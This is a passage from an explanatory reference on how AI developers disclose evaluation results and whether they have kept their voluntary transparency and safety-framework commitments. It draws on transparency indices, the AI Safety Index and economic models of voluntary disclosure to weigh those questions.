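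Some of these omissions match gaps in the guidance. Staufer and colleagues also read 21 governance documents, including laws, voluntary frameworks and company policies. Eight required or recommended disclosing information about integrity, and only two did so for access. Someone who followed most of these documents would still have produced a report with the same omissions.

A three-point scale is crude, and the scores measure only how thoroughly a report describes something. A report stating that nobody had reviewed its method, and explaining why, would get full marks on that point.

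### Developers and outsiders on social impacts

The best evaluations of effects such as bias and pollution often appear outside the developer's report. Reuel and colleagues graded their 186 release reports and 248 later sources on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, uneven performance between groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of people who label data or moderate content. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' evaluations averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64.

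Developers' reports still tended to receive lower grades than outsiders' reports after adjustment for factors such as the year, the type of organisation and whether the model was open. The log-odds ratio ranged from −2.22 to −4.66 depending on the subject. This means the odds of a developer's report earning a higher grade were about one-ninth of an outsider's on the subject with the smallest gap, and less than one-hundredth on the subject with the largest.

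These figures probably exaggerate how badly developers write up the tests they do run. A developer's report gets a zero for each of the seven subjects it leaves out. The researchers found outside papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so a paper found by searching for bias tests will almost always contain one. Such a paper is apparently not penalized for leaving out other subjects, since its average could hardly be close to 3 if it got a zero for not covering carbon emissions. The comparison can still help readers decide where to look, because it shows that a developer's report is unlikely to have much on these subjects.

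Outsiders can test a model for bias once they have access to it, but they can't observe how much electricity its training used or what the data labellers earned. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned labour, and outside sources had almost nothing on it. Sometimes even the developer lacks the information. One interviewee said that some computing providers won't reveal the zip code of their data centre, which makes environmental impact hard to estimate.

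Reporting on the environment has declined sharply. The average grade fell from 2.25 for the four sampled models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. Because there are so few models per quarter, some of the change reflects which companies happened to release something. Reporting also declined within individual companies, though. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release in the sample.

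To check the grading, two people independently graded 390 items and discussed their disagreements. The researchers disclose that some of them had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

### A hundred thousand scores

Reading reports by hand limits a review to a few hundred documents. *Evaluation Cards*, released in June 2026, automates the job. Its software combines a community repository of test results, machine-written descriptions of benchmarks, and catalogues of models. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results, and it attaches four signals to the results:

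- *Reproducibility* shows whether the record contains the minimum settings needed to run the test again.
- *Completeness* is the share of 28 fields of documentation that are filled in for a benchmark.
- *Provenance* identifies whether the developer or someone else reported the score.
- *Comparability* flags cases where scores for the same model on the same benchmark differ by more than 5%.

The reproducibility check requires only two settings for an ordinary benchmark, the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Even so, 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one required setting. Tests of agents also require a record of the plan and the limits on the agent's work, and no entry for an agent benchmark had either. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The developers' entries for these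 contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

Some of these fields may be blank even though the developer reported the information. For example, a developer may have given the temperature on page 90 of a PDF without anyone copying it into the repository. The researchers acknowledge that a field can be empty because the information "was not captured", and that results missing from the database may differ systematically from those in it.

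The median benchmark scored 10.7% for completeness, equivalent to three of 28 fields, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a machine-written description to fill in the other fields. For GPT-5, benchmarks with a description scored 93% and those without scored 11%. The low median therefore mainly reflects the two-thirds of benchmarks that had no description in the database, many of which may be well documented in their original papers.

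The provenance signal shows that a second party seldom confirms a score. Only one party, usually not the developer, had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Results available only from the developer were most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

When several organisations reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases (52%). For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, reported scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%.

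Chance explains some of the smaller differences, because the threshold doesn't account for the length of the test. The model described earlier in this reference always gets 70 of 100 questions right and has an even chance on each of another 26. If two organisations gave it the same 100 questions under identical conditions, their scores would still differ by more than five points about one time in eight. Chance can't explain a gap of 41 points. The Llama figures may come from different test settings, or from different models under one name, since Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes.

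*Evaluation Cards* gives no letter grades or pass marks because companies might present a high completeness score as proof that their tests were good, when the score shows only that the tests were documented.

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) designed a short summary of a model's evaluations in *EvalCards*, a separate proposal with a nearly identical name. They tried to fill it in for three models from public sources, and their attempt shows how much work it takes to recover the missing details by hand.

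For OLMo 2, an open model, the researchers often had to consult the original benchmark papers to learn how a score was calculated. Its developer reported safety as one average over six datasets, so a reader can't tell whether the model did badly on toxicity, for example, and well on everything else. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the release announcement said that the training data covered 119 languages but didn't make clear which of them the developer had tested, so the researchers worked out a list of 63 from the benchmarks. They found no safety results for the model. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not determine which metrics or prompts were used for the benchmark scores, and the announcement described an internal safety review without giving its findings.

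Dhar and colleagues found no structured procedure for disputing a published result at any of the three developers. The format is still preliminary, and they have not yet tested whether it helps readers.

### Safety benchmarks beside capability benchmarks

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, has two tables showing which benchmarks developers reported for seven leading models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. One table covers nine well-known capability benchmarks and the other covers nine safety or "responsible AI" benchmarks. Of the 63 possible entries in each table, developers filled 36 for capability and five for safety. Three of the five safety entries are for Claude Opus 4.5, and Grok 4.1 has no entries in either table.

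Stanford HAI cautions that this does not mean developers ignore safety, since they also run internal tests and red-teaming. The tables record only named public benchmarks, so a developer could publish extensive results from its own safety tests and still have an empty column. Five out of 63 is therefore a poor measure of how much safety testing companies do or publish. It does show how hard it is to compare models on safety, because nobody else can reproduce the results of each company's private tests. Outside testers fill some of the gap, but Stanford HAI notes that the best-known public evaluators concentrate on reasoning, coding and similar abilities.

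Companies that write about safety may still give little evidence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) covers models whose weights anyone can download. How a model card discussed safety depended more on which company wrote it than on the model's popularity or technical features. Many cards warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing how anyone tested for this or under what conditions the safeguards fail. Developers also often don't say whether they trained a model on another model's output, so people who build on it can't tell whether its refusal behavior came from its own developer or from another model.

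Makers of image and video generators disclose even less. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checked the public documents for 14 widely used generators for any evaluation related to child safety or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Among the systems that had a model or system card, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to the subject. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card at all. The study did not test the products, and it warns that companies may have safeguards they haven't documented.

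### What a blank or a tick can mean

When a report covered by any of these reviews omits a test result, the developer may have skipped the test, kept the result private, shared the details with a government institute, as several companies do, or published them somewhere the reviewers did not look. The reviewers cannot tell which from the omission alone, and asking the company helps only if it is willing to answer and someone can check what it says.

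A tick is just as ambiguous, because these checklists, like STREAM, give credit for disclosure regardless of the method's quality. This avoids penalizing companies for admitting problems, but it also means a well-documented bad test can outscore a poorly documented good one.

Another problem with totals is that they usually give every item the same weight. The number of questions in a test is easy to report and readers can often look it up, but only the developer can say what result would have led it to delay a release. A report that includes only the first of these gets the same total as one that includes only the second, although the second is much more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the conclusion.

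Reviews are more useful when they focus on a few details that are easy to provide and hard to recover later. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, proposes that journals require papers to state the exact version of the model, match their claims to the capability level of the model tested, and, where relevant, state whether its reasoning mode was on. This would add about two sentences to a typical paper. Developers could do the same for every score they publish, although readers would still not know whether the test was any good.

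### Have the gaps closed?

The reviews from 2026 suggest that many gaps remain, but they can't show a trend because they cover different documents and use different checklists. The clearest evidence would come from scoring newer reports against STREAM with the same method, as its reviewers recommend. In 2025, those reviewers had the impression that model reports had become more detailed. According to Stanford HAI, however, the co-chairs of the AI Index wrote in 2026 that frontier labs were "disclosing less" and that independent tests did not always confirm developers' results. Both views could be right if companies now write more about dangerous capabilities and less about subjects such as training data, which count heavily in company-wide scores like the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

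Recent reports contain some details that were scarce in 2025, such as the interval around Anthropic's estimate of capability growth and METR's account of what Anthropic had redacted, both discussed in the previous section. The *Audit Cards* survey rarely found information about the terms on which testers worked, which METR's account provides.

Other gaps remain. Mowshowitz criticised the Mythos 5.2 system card for its unclear biological threshold, the kind of omission that the STREAM reviewers found in all three reports from spring 2025. Anthropic is also one of the more forthcoming companies, so its progress is little evidence of progress at the others.

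## Have companies kept their promises to publish?

Most leading developers have published the kinds of document they promised. Some published late or gave little detail, and several have since rewritten their promises. Few of these cases are clear breaches, because the promises were loosely worded. The most important promises are the ones companies made to the White House in 2023 and to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

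### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the sixth, the companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the company's safety evaluations, the results of adversarial testing, important limitations and a discussion of risks such as bias.

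Nearly every part of that sentence leaves room for interpretation. The text doesn't define "significant". The commitments cover only models that are more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", so a company could release a popular model that doesn't exceed that frontier without publishing a report. It isn't clear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of the release. Tests for dangerous capabilities belong in the report only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and the company decides what is responsible. The text also sets no deadline or minimum level of detail. The developer from earlier sections could mention its 83% in one sentence a month after release and plausibly claim to have kept the promise.

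Eight more companies signed in September 2023. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) has the same wording on reports, but the scope changed to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. This is stricter for a company that trails the leaders, since it has committed to report on any model that surpasses its previous best. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

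The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had 16 original signatories, and more joined by February 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has an unofficial copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments' clearest promise is that each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Outsiders can easily check whether the document exists.

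The Seoul text is vaguer about evaluations than the White House's and omits its list of what a report should include. Companies affirm only that they will "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They also promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, but may withhold details that would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" if the harm would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company decides for itself whether protecting its secrets outweighs that benefit. It should still share what it withholds with trusted parties such as its home government, "as appropriate".

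In an earlier promise, made at the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

### Sixteen companies and 30 questions

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Seven are about public reporting, including whether the company reports its model's capabilities, safety evaluations and adversarial testing. The researchers answered each question for all 16 companies using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They searched by hand and used an AI search tool to find more documents.

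The average score was 53%, though *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gives 52% in the abstract of its journal version. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places with at least 60% each: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Earlier signatories also tended to score higher, but they are largely the same companies.

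Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who stole the weights could use them to run the model. Companies averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored any points. The three questions covered whether a company described its cybersecurity for weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

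These scores measure evidence of compliance, which can differ a good deal from actual compliance. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public document. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish, and a company may have good reasons for not describing its defences against theft. The low score for weight security is therefore weak evidence that companies guard their weights badly. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so the commitment hardly applies to them.

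A yes can also mislead, because the company might have done the same thing without making the commitment. The researchers therefore recommend that future commitments be more precise, fit each company's role in the industry, and require signatories to report after six months on what they did to keep each promise. The White House set up no way to monitor the 2023 commitments.

### Who has published a safety framework

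By December 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Four organisations had joined the original 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments by then, making 20 in all. Adding the list of missing frameworks in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* accounts for all of them:

| Status in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
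| Safety framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Related document only | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a safety framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| None | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten months after the deadline, 60% of the signatories had kept the clearest promise. The rest included the French company Mistral, several Chinese companies and a research institute in the United Arab Emirates. Most of the largest US developers had published something.

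Little had changed by June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard by a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, covered nine companies. It found frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none at Mistral, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, so they broke no promise made there. Mistral and Z.ai did sign, and their frameworks were 16 months overdue.

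A published framework may still leave out much of what its author promised. At Seoul, companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and to neither develop nor deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. METR found the following in the 12 frameworks:

- Nine define capability thresholds. Those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia don't, although the Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimated risk.
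- Nine say when the company would halt a deployment, and eight say when it would halt development. Cohere's has neither.
- Seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests.
- All 12 say how the company may update the framework.

Frameworks are especially weak for disclosure if they don't commit the company to elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full capabilities. If the company tests its model half-heartedly, the results may never reach a threshold, and the company would then not have to publish or do anything more.

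*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks and found their commitments so vague that readers would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its promises. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score only 54%, but that is three times the median. Much of the gap between the typical framework and that 54% therefore consists of practices that at least one competitor already follows.

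### Late, thin and missing model reports

Two releases in spring 2025 drew attention to companies' promises to publish reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a model card. A Google product head told the news site TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental". The product head said the company had tested the model's safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available. The card appeared on 16 April, and critics complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities. The STREAM review discussed in the previous section also found gaps in Google DeepMind's reporting on biology tests that spring.

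Google's explanation is hard to reconcile with the White House text, which covers "public releases" with no exception for experimental ones, and the public was already using the model. But the text sets no deadline, so publishing the card three weeks after release arguably kept the promise. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and the wording makes both positions defensible.

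OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said there would be no separate system card because it was not a frontier model. This was consistent with the wording of both sets of commitments, which concern models at or beyond the frontier, since OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models. However, GPT-4.1 was meant for programmers to build into their products, and safety results were as useful to them as to users of the most capable models. The case shows that the company decides which releases the promise covers.

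xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no report and published a model card in August. Its safety framework was also late. The company published a draft in February 2025, just in time for the summit in France, and said that it would finish a revised version within three months. That version came out in August too.

In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers were mainly concerned that companies reported too little. One wrote that xAI's risk assessment had "gaping holes", including no data on whether its models could automate AI research. Meta had expanded its evaluations but omitted tests for manipulation. Google DeepMind's model cards were less detailed than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The other four companies had published little that the reviewers could assess.

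OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only after "some period of broad internal use". None of the promises on public reports clearly covers that period, because they apply to releases. Models that a company keeps for its own staff may never get a report at all. The reviewers credited OpenAI as the only company to explain how its external tests related to internal use, but it also lost some credit for a problem that its competitors may have and not have disclosed.

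### How companies rewrite their own promises

Checking whether a company followed its safety framework requires knowing which version applied at the time. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, four from September 2023 to May 2025 and five from February 2026 onwards. Tests run in 2025 on a model released under version 2.2, for example, had to meet different rules from tests on a model released under version 3.0.

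Some revisions to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are corrections or clarifications, but version 3.0, published in February 2026, changed its central promise. Anthropic had said it would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever other companies did. The new version removed the commitment to pause alone. According to the Future of Life Institute's report, Anthropic now promises "consideration" of a pause that depends on what its competitors are doing.

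Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and no single company could put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

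The argument about competitors has some force, since a pause by one company does little about a danger that several are creating. But that was as true in 2023, when the company made the promise knowing that others might not follow, as it was in 2026. The argument about unclear tests is a reason for more caution if evaluations can't show that a model is below a threshold. Unclear tests also make it easier to avoid a promise that depends on them.

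The same policy strengthened some of Anthropic's reporting, though it commits the company to do less about what it finds. The reviewers credited it with external review of the company's risk reports and third-party checks on whether the company follows its own procedures, and they judged it the most detailed framework of the five.

According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, retreated from earlier commitments. It says that OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer said that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, before Anthropic's change, so that change cannot have caused OpenAI's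 revision.

Under the Seoul commitments, companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that they publicly explain the changes and their reasons, as Anthropic did for its revisions. But the companies also committed, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. A company could therefore change its thresholds without breaking the commitments, but it would probably break them if it crossed its thresholds and continued because a rival had done so. No company has announced that it has done this.

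### Why the transparency index fell

The most cited evidence on whether companies publish more than they used to, regardless of what they promised, comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses, from its training data to how people use its products. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025 (the paper's summary rounds it down to 40).

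Much of this fall reflects a change in which companies the index scored. Four of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition were new. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged 29. The nine returning companies averaged 49, down from about 55 in 2024, a fall of about six points compared with 17 for the overall average.

The nine companies' scores moved in different directions. IBM's rose to 95, the highest in the index's history, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, also improved. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2.

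The questions also changed between 2024 and 2025. Nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers had rewritten, split or merged the other 36. Some became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for vaguely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. A company that published the same information in both years could easily have lost points.

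The way the researchers gathered information also affected the scores. In 2024, 14 companies filled in reports for the index, disclosing an average of 16.6 items each for the first time. Only seven filled in reports in 2025, and the researchers searched public documents themselves for the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Some of the change in scores therefore reflects companies being less willing to cooperate with the researchers, which is also a loss of transparency, but of a different kind.

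Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. In 2024, the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model. In 2025 it did not, though it remained one of the top three. Cases like this are better evidence of declining disclosure than the headline average, because they compare the same company on the same item.

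The index's findings on evaluations are more useful than its trend, because they describe a single year and don't depend on how the questions changed:

| What the company disclosed | Companies (out of 13) |
|---|---|
| Capability tests, published when the model was released | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| How far the training data overlapped with the tests | 0 |
| Risk tests run before release and published with it | 4 |
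| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Outside parties contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |

All but one of the companies published capability scores, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk tests at release. Amazon, Google and Meta didn't meet that standard, although all three had made the White House commitments in July 2023. They may still have kept those commitments, since the index required publication at release and the White House text did not. Google's result is consistent with the late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model the index used to score it.

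No company disclosed enough about the overlap between its training data and its tests for readers to judge how much memorised answers had raised its benchmark scores.

One comparison suggests that companies have become more open about security. Wang and colleagues found no public information about weight security at 11 of 16 companies, while Wan and colleagues later found that eight of 13 described how they prevent theft of their models. The two studies covered different sets of companies and asked different questions, but Wan and colleagues say their index led some companies to make new disclosures. Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information, both earned the index's point for describing their protections against theft. Asking companies a precise question appears to have prompted disclosures that their general commitment had not.

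### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, grades companies on their safety practices as a whole, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores only disclosure. The institute uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling extremely capable AI), governance, and information sharing. It collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. xAI did not answer, for the first time since the index began.

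Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the areas that matched their expertise. They could weight the indicators within each area as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0, and then averaged the areas.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | B+ | 2.66 |
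| OpenAI | C+ | B− | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | 2.01 |
| Meta | C− | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | D− | 0.33 |

The reviewers' main complaint about the published frameworks was that outsiders can't tell which test results would trigger stronger safeguards, because few thresholds are quantitative. It is also often unclear who would act. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, Google DeepMind has not made clear which internal body could halt a deployment without executive approval, and xAI names no decision-maker. The reviewers also found that almost no company had a genuinely independent audit of its safety evaluations.

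The grades for frameworks depend on more than what companies have written. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework, got a D− partly because they have dedicated safety teams, while DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. The information-sharing grade covers policy positions as well as disclosure. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a company that publishes every evaluation it runs could still lose credit for not endorsing it.

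The largest weakness, which the institute acknowledges, is that it relies mostly on what companies choose to publish and has to assume that official reports are true. It says this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. Because each reviewer chooses the weights, two reviewers could also reach the same grade for different reasons.

For tracking trends, however, this index has an advantage over the Foundation Model Transparency Index, because 35 of its 37 indicators were also in the previous edition, from winter 2025. Of the eight companies in both editions, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek received lower overall grades in 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud stayed the same, and only Meta improved. The two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, gave reviewers more reasons to mark companies down, so some of that decline may be unrelated to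 what the companies published.

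## Why do companies disclose, and why do they hold back?

IBM and xAI ranked at opposite ends of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, although both were largely free to choose what to publish. Economists have studied such choices since the early 1980s, mostly for consumer goods and company accounts. In their simplest model, companies voluntarily disclose nearly everything. AI developers disclose less than this model predicts, and later models suggest several reasons why.

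### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but cannot lie. If the label says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by printing the true number, even if the seller is a monopolist.

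Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product but cannot misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer assumes that whatever is missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman reveals everything. Similarly, a buyer who knew that our developer had run seven science tests and published only the 83% would assume that the other six went badly.

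When developers with better models disclose their quality, buyers pay less for the rest, which can push more developers to disclose. Economists call this unravelling. Suppose developers' models are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and a fully informed buyer would pay one dollar per point. If every developer is silent, buyers pay the average, $50, so any developer above 50 gains by publishing its score. The remaining silent models are then worth $25 on average, so everyone above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain.

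### What a cost does

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure, such as the expense of having the information checked or the harm from letting rivals see it. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, express the outcome in one equation:

*P* = E(*x* | *x* < *P* + *c*)

Here *x* is a model's quality, *c* is the cost of disclosing it and *P* is what buyers pay for a model whose developer doesn't disclose. A developer discloses only if *x* − *c* is at least *P*. Buyers know this, so *P* equals the average quality of the models whose developers would lose by disclosing.

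If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that average is (*P* + *c*)/2, so *P* equals *c*. If disclosing costs $15, a model with no disclosure sells for $15, and every developer with quality below 30 stays silent. A developer at 25 would net $10 by publishing, less than the $15 it gets by staying silent. If our developer's quality is 83, it nets $68 and publishes. The table shows how the market reaches this outcome.

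| Step | No cost: price of a silent model | No cost: who publishes | Cost of $15: price of a silent model | Cost of $15: who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | Above 50 | $50 | Above 65 |
| 2 | $25 | Above 25 | $32.50 | Above 47.5 |
| 3 | $12.50 | Above 12.5 | $23.75 | Above 38.75 |
| End | $0 | Everyone above 0 | $15 | 30 and above |

In this example the cut-off is always twice the cost of publishing, so nobody publishes at a cost of $50, and halving the cost would halve the number of silent developers. Standard templates could lower that cost, which is the best economic argument for them. NIST has heard from many in industry that standardising AI documentation would reduce the time and expertise needed to write and read it.

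Bertomeu and colleagues warn that the cost of disclosing does not always prevent full disclosure. If a few products are disastrously bad, buyers will pay so little for a product whose seller discloses nothing that even sellers of poor products would rather bear the cost.

### Silence with an innocent explanation

In 1985, Ronald Dye dropped a different assumption, that buyers know the seller has the information. Suppose disclosure is free again, but one developer in four never ran the test and outsiders can't tell which. Developers with bad results can now pass as untested. In our example, everyone who ran the test and scored below about 33 stays silent, and buyers pay about $33 for a silent model. Half of the silent developers have no result, and the other half are hiding a bad one. The untested models are worth $50 on average, so their developers lose about $17 on average because buyers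 can't tell them from those hiding bad results.

The two problems are worse together. If disclosing costs $15 and one developer in four is untested, the cut-off rises to 50.

Similarly, *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether his silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. AI developers also get many inconclusive results, and Anthropic gave them as one reason for rewriting its safety policy.

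Bertomeu and colleagues combine these models by letting the cost of disclosure vary by company and assuming that only the company knows it. Dye's model is then the special case in which the cost is either zero or infinite. They tested the idea on companies' forecasts of their own earnings. Companies published a good deal of bad news, which a model with a single fixed cost would not predict. The estimated costs were high on average and varied widely. If AI developers are similar, a silent company may have good results and an unusually strong reason to keep them private.

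### Do the assumptions hold for AI evaluations?

Grossman's argument applies only to claims that buyers can easily check after the sale. He contrasts a diamond's weight, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A score on a public benchmark falls between the two. A buyer could repeat the test with the right settings, but few companies publish the code and prompts needed. A score on a private set of biology questions is closer to the doctor's claim.

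Scores are also imprecise, which weakens the incentive to publish. Verrecchia showed in 1990 that companies disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding it then does them more harm, as Richardson explains in *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001). In our example, suppose buyers trust a test only enough to move their estimate halfway from the average of 50 towards the published score. Our developer's 83 would raise their estimate to 66.5. If publishing costs $15, every developer that scored below 60 would stay silent, whereas the cutoff was 30 when buyers fully believed the score.

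Grossman proposed that sellers whose quality is hard to verify offer a warranty against something buyers can easily observe, such as a car breaking down. A developer could promise customers their money back if its customer service agent issues too many wrong refunds. But his model requires the chance of a breakdown to depend only on the seller's quality, and an agent's error rate also depends on the customer's instructions, data and tools. A developer might reasonably refuse to guarantee a good AI model because of how some customers would use it.

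Buyers must also notice what is missing. A car buyer knows to ask about mileage, but there is no agreed list of tests that every AI model should undergo, and none of the reporting standards requires a developer to list every test it ran. Buyers who don't know a test exists won't hold its absence against the developer.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use quality information about AI systems. Participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Some participants saw no quality information, some saw each system's accuracy, and one group also saw a score for the quality of each system's data. Showing accuracy alone helped people avoid poor systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, but did not change how often people used AI.

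Full disclosure worked less well than the theory would suggest. The group that saw both scores avoided the poor systems but delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. On average, they lost about 20% compared with delegating everything. If real buyers behave this way, a developer with an excellent model gains less from proving its quality than Grossman's seller would. However, the researchers decided what information to show, so the experiment could not test whether sellers would volunteer it. Every system also had the same kind of label, unlike in the real market.

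Real reports are harder to compare, as the three companies' differing accounts of the virology test in spring 2025 showed. Grossman also assumes that all buyers agree on what makes a product better. A high score for finding security flaws may attract a company that wants its software tested but worry a regulator, so a developer may not know whether publishing the score will help or hurt it.

### What publishing costs a developer

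Amironesei and Dunietz, in NIST's draft on public documentation, list 11 kinds of outcome that documentation can affect. They deliberately avoid sorting them into benefits and drawbacks, because the same outcome can be welcome to one company and unwelcome to another. These are the most relevant to evaluations:

| Outcome | How publishing can hurt the developer | How it can help |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time and money | Reports take work to write and check | Good records make later reports and decisions easier |
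| Release speed | Extra steps can delay a launch | Staff find the information they need faster |
| Malicious use | Details can help attackers | — |
| Trade secrets | Rivals can infer what the company is working on | — |
| Accountability | Outsiders can question its decisions | Staff examine their own decisions more carefully |
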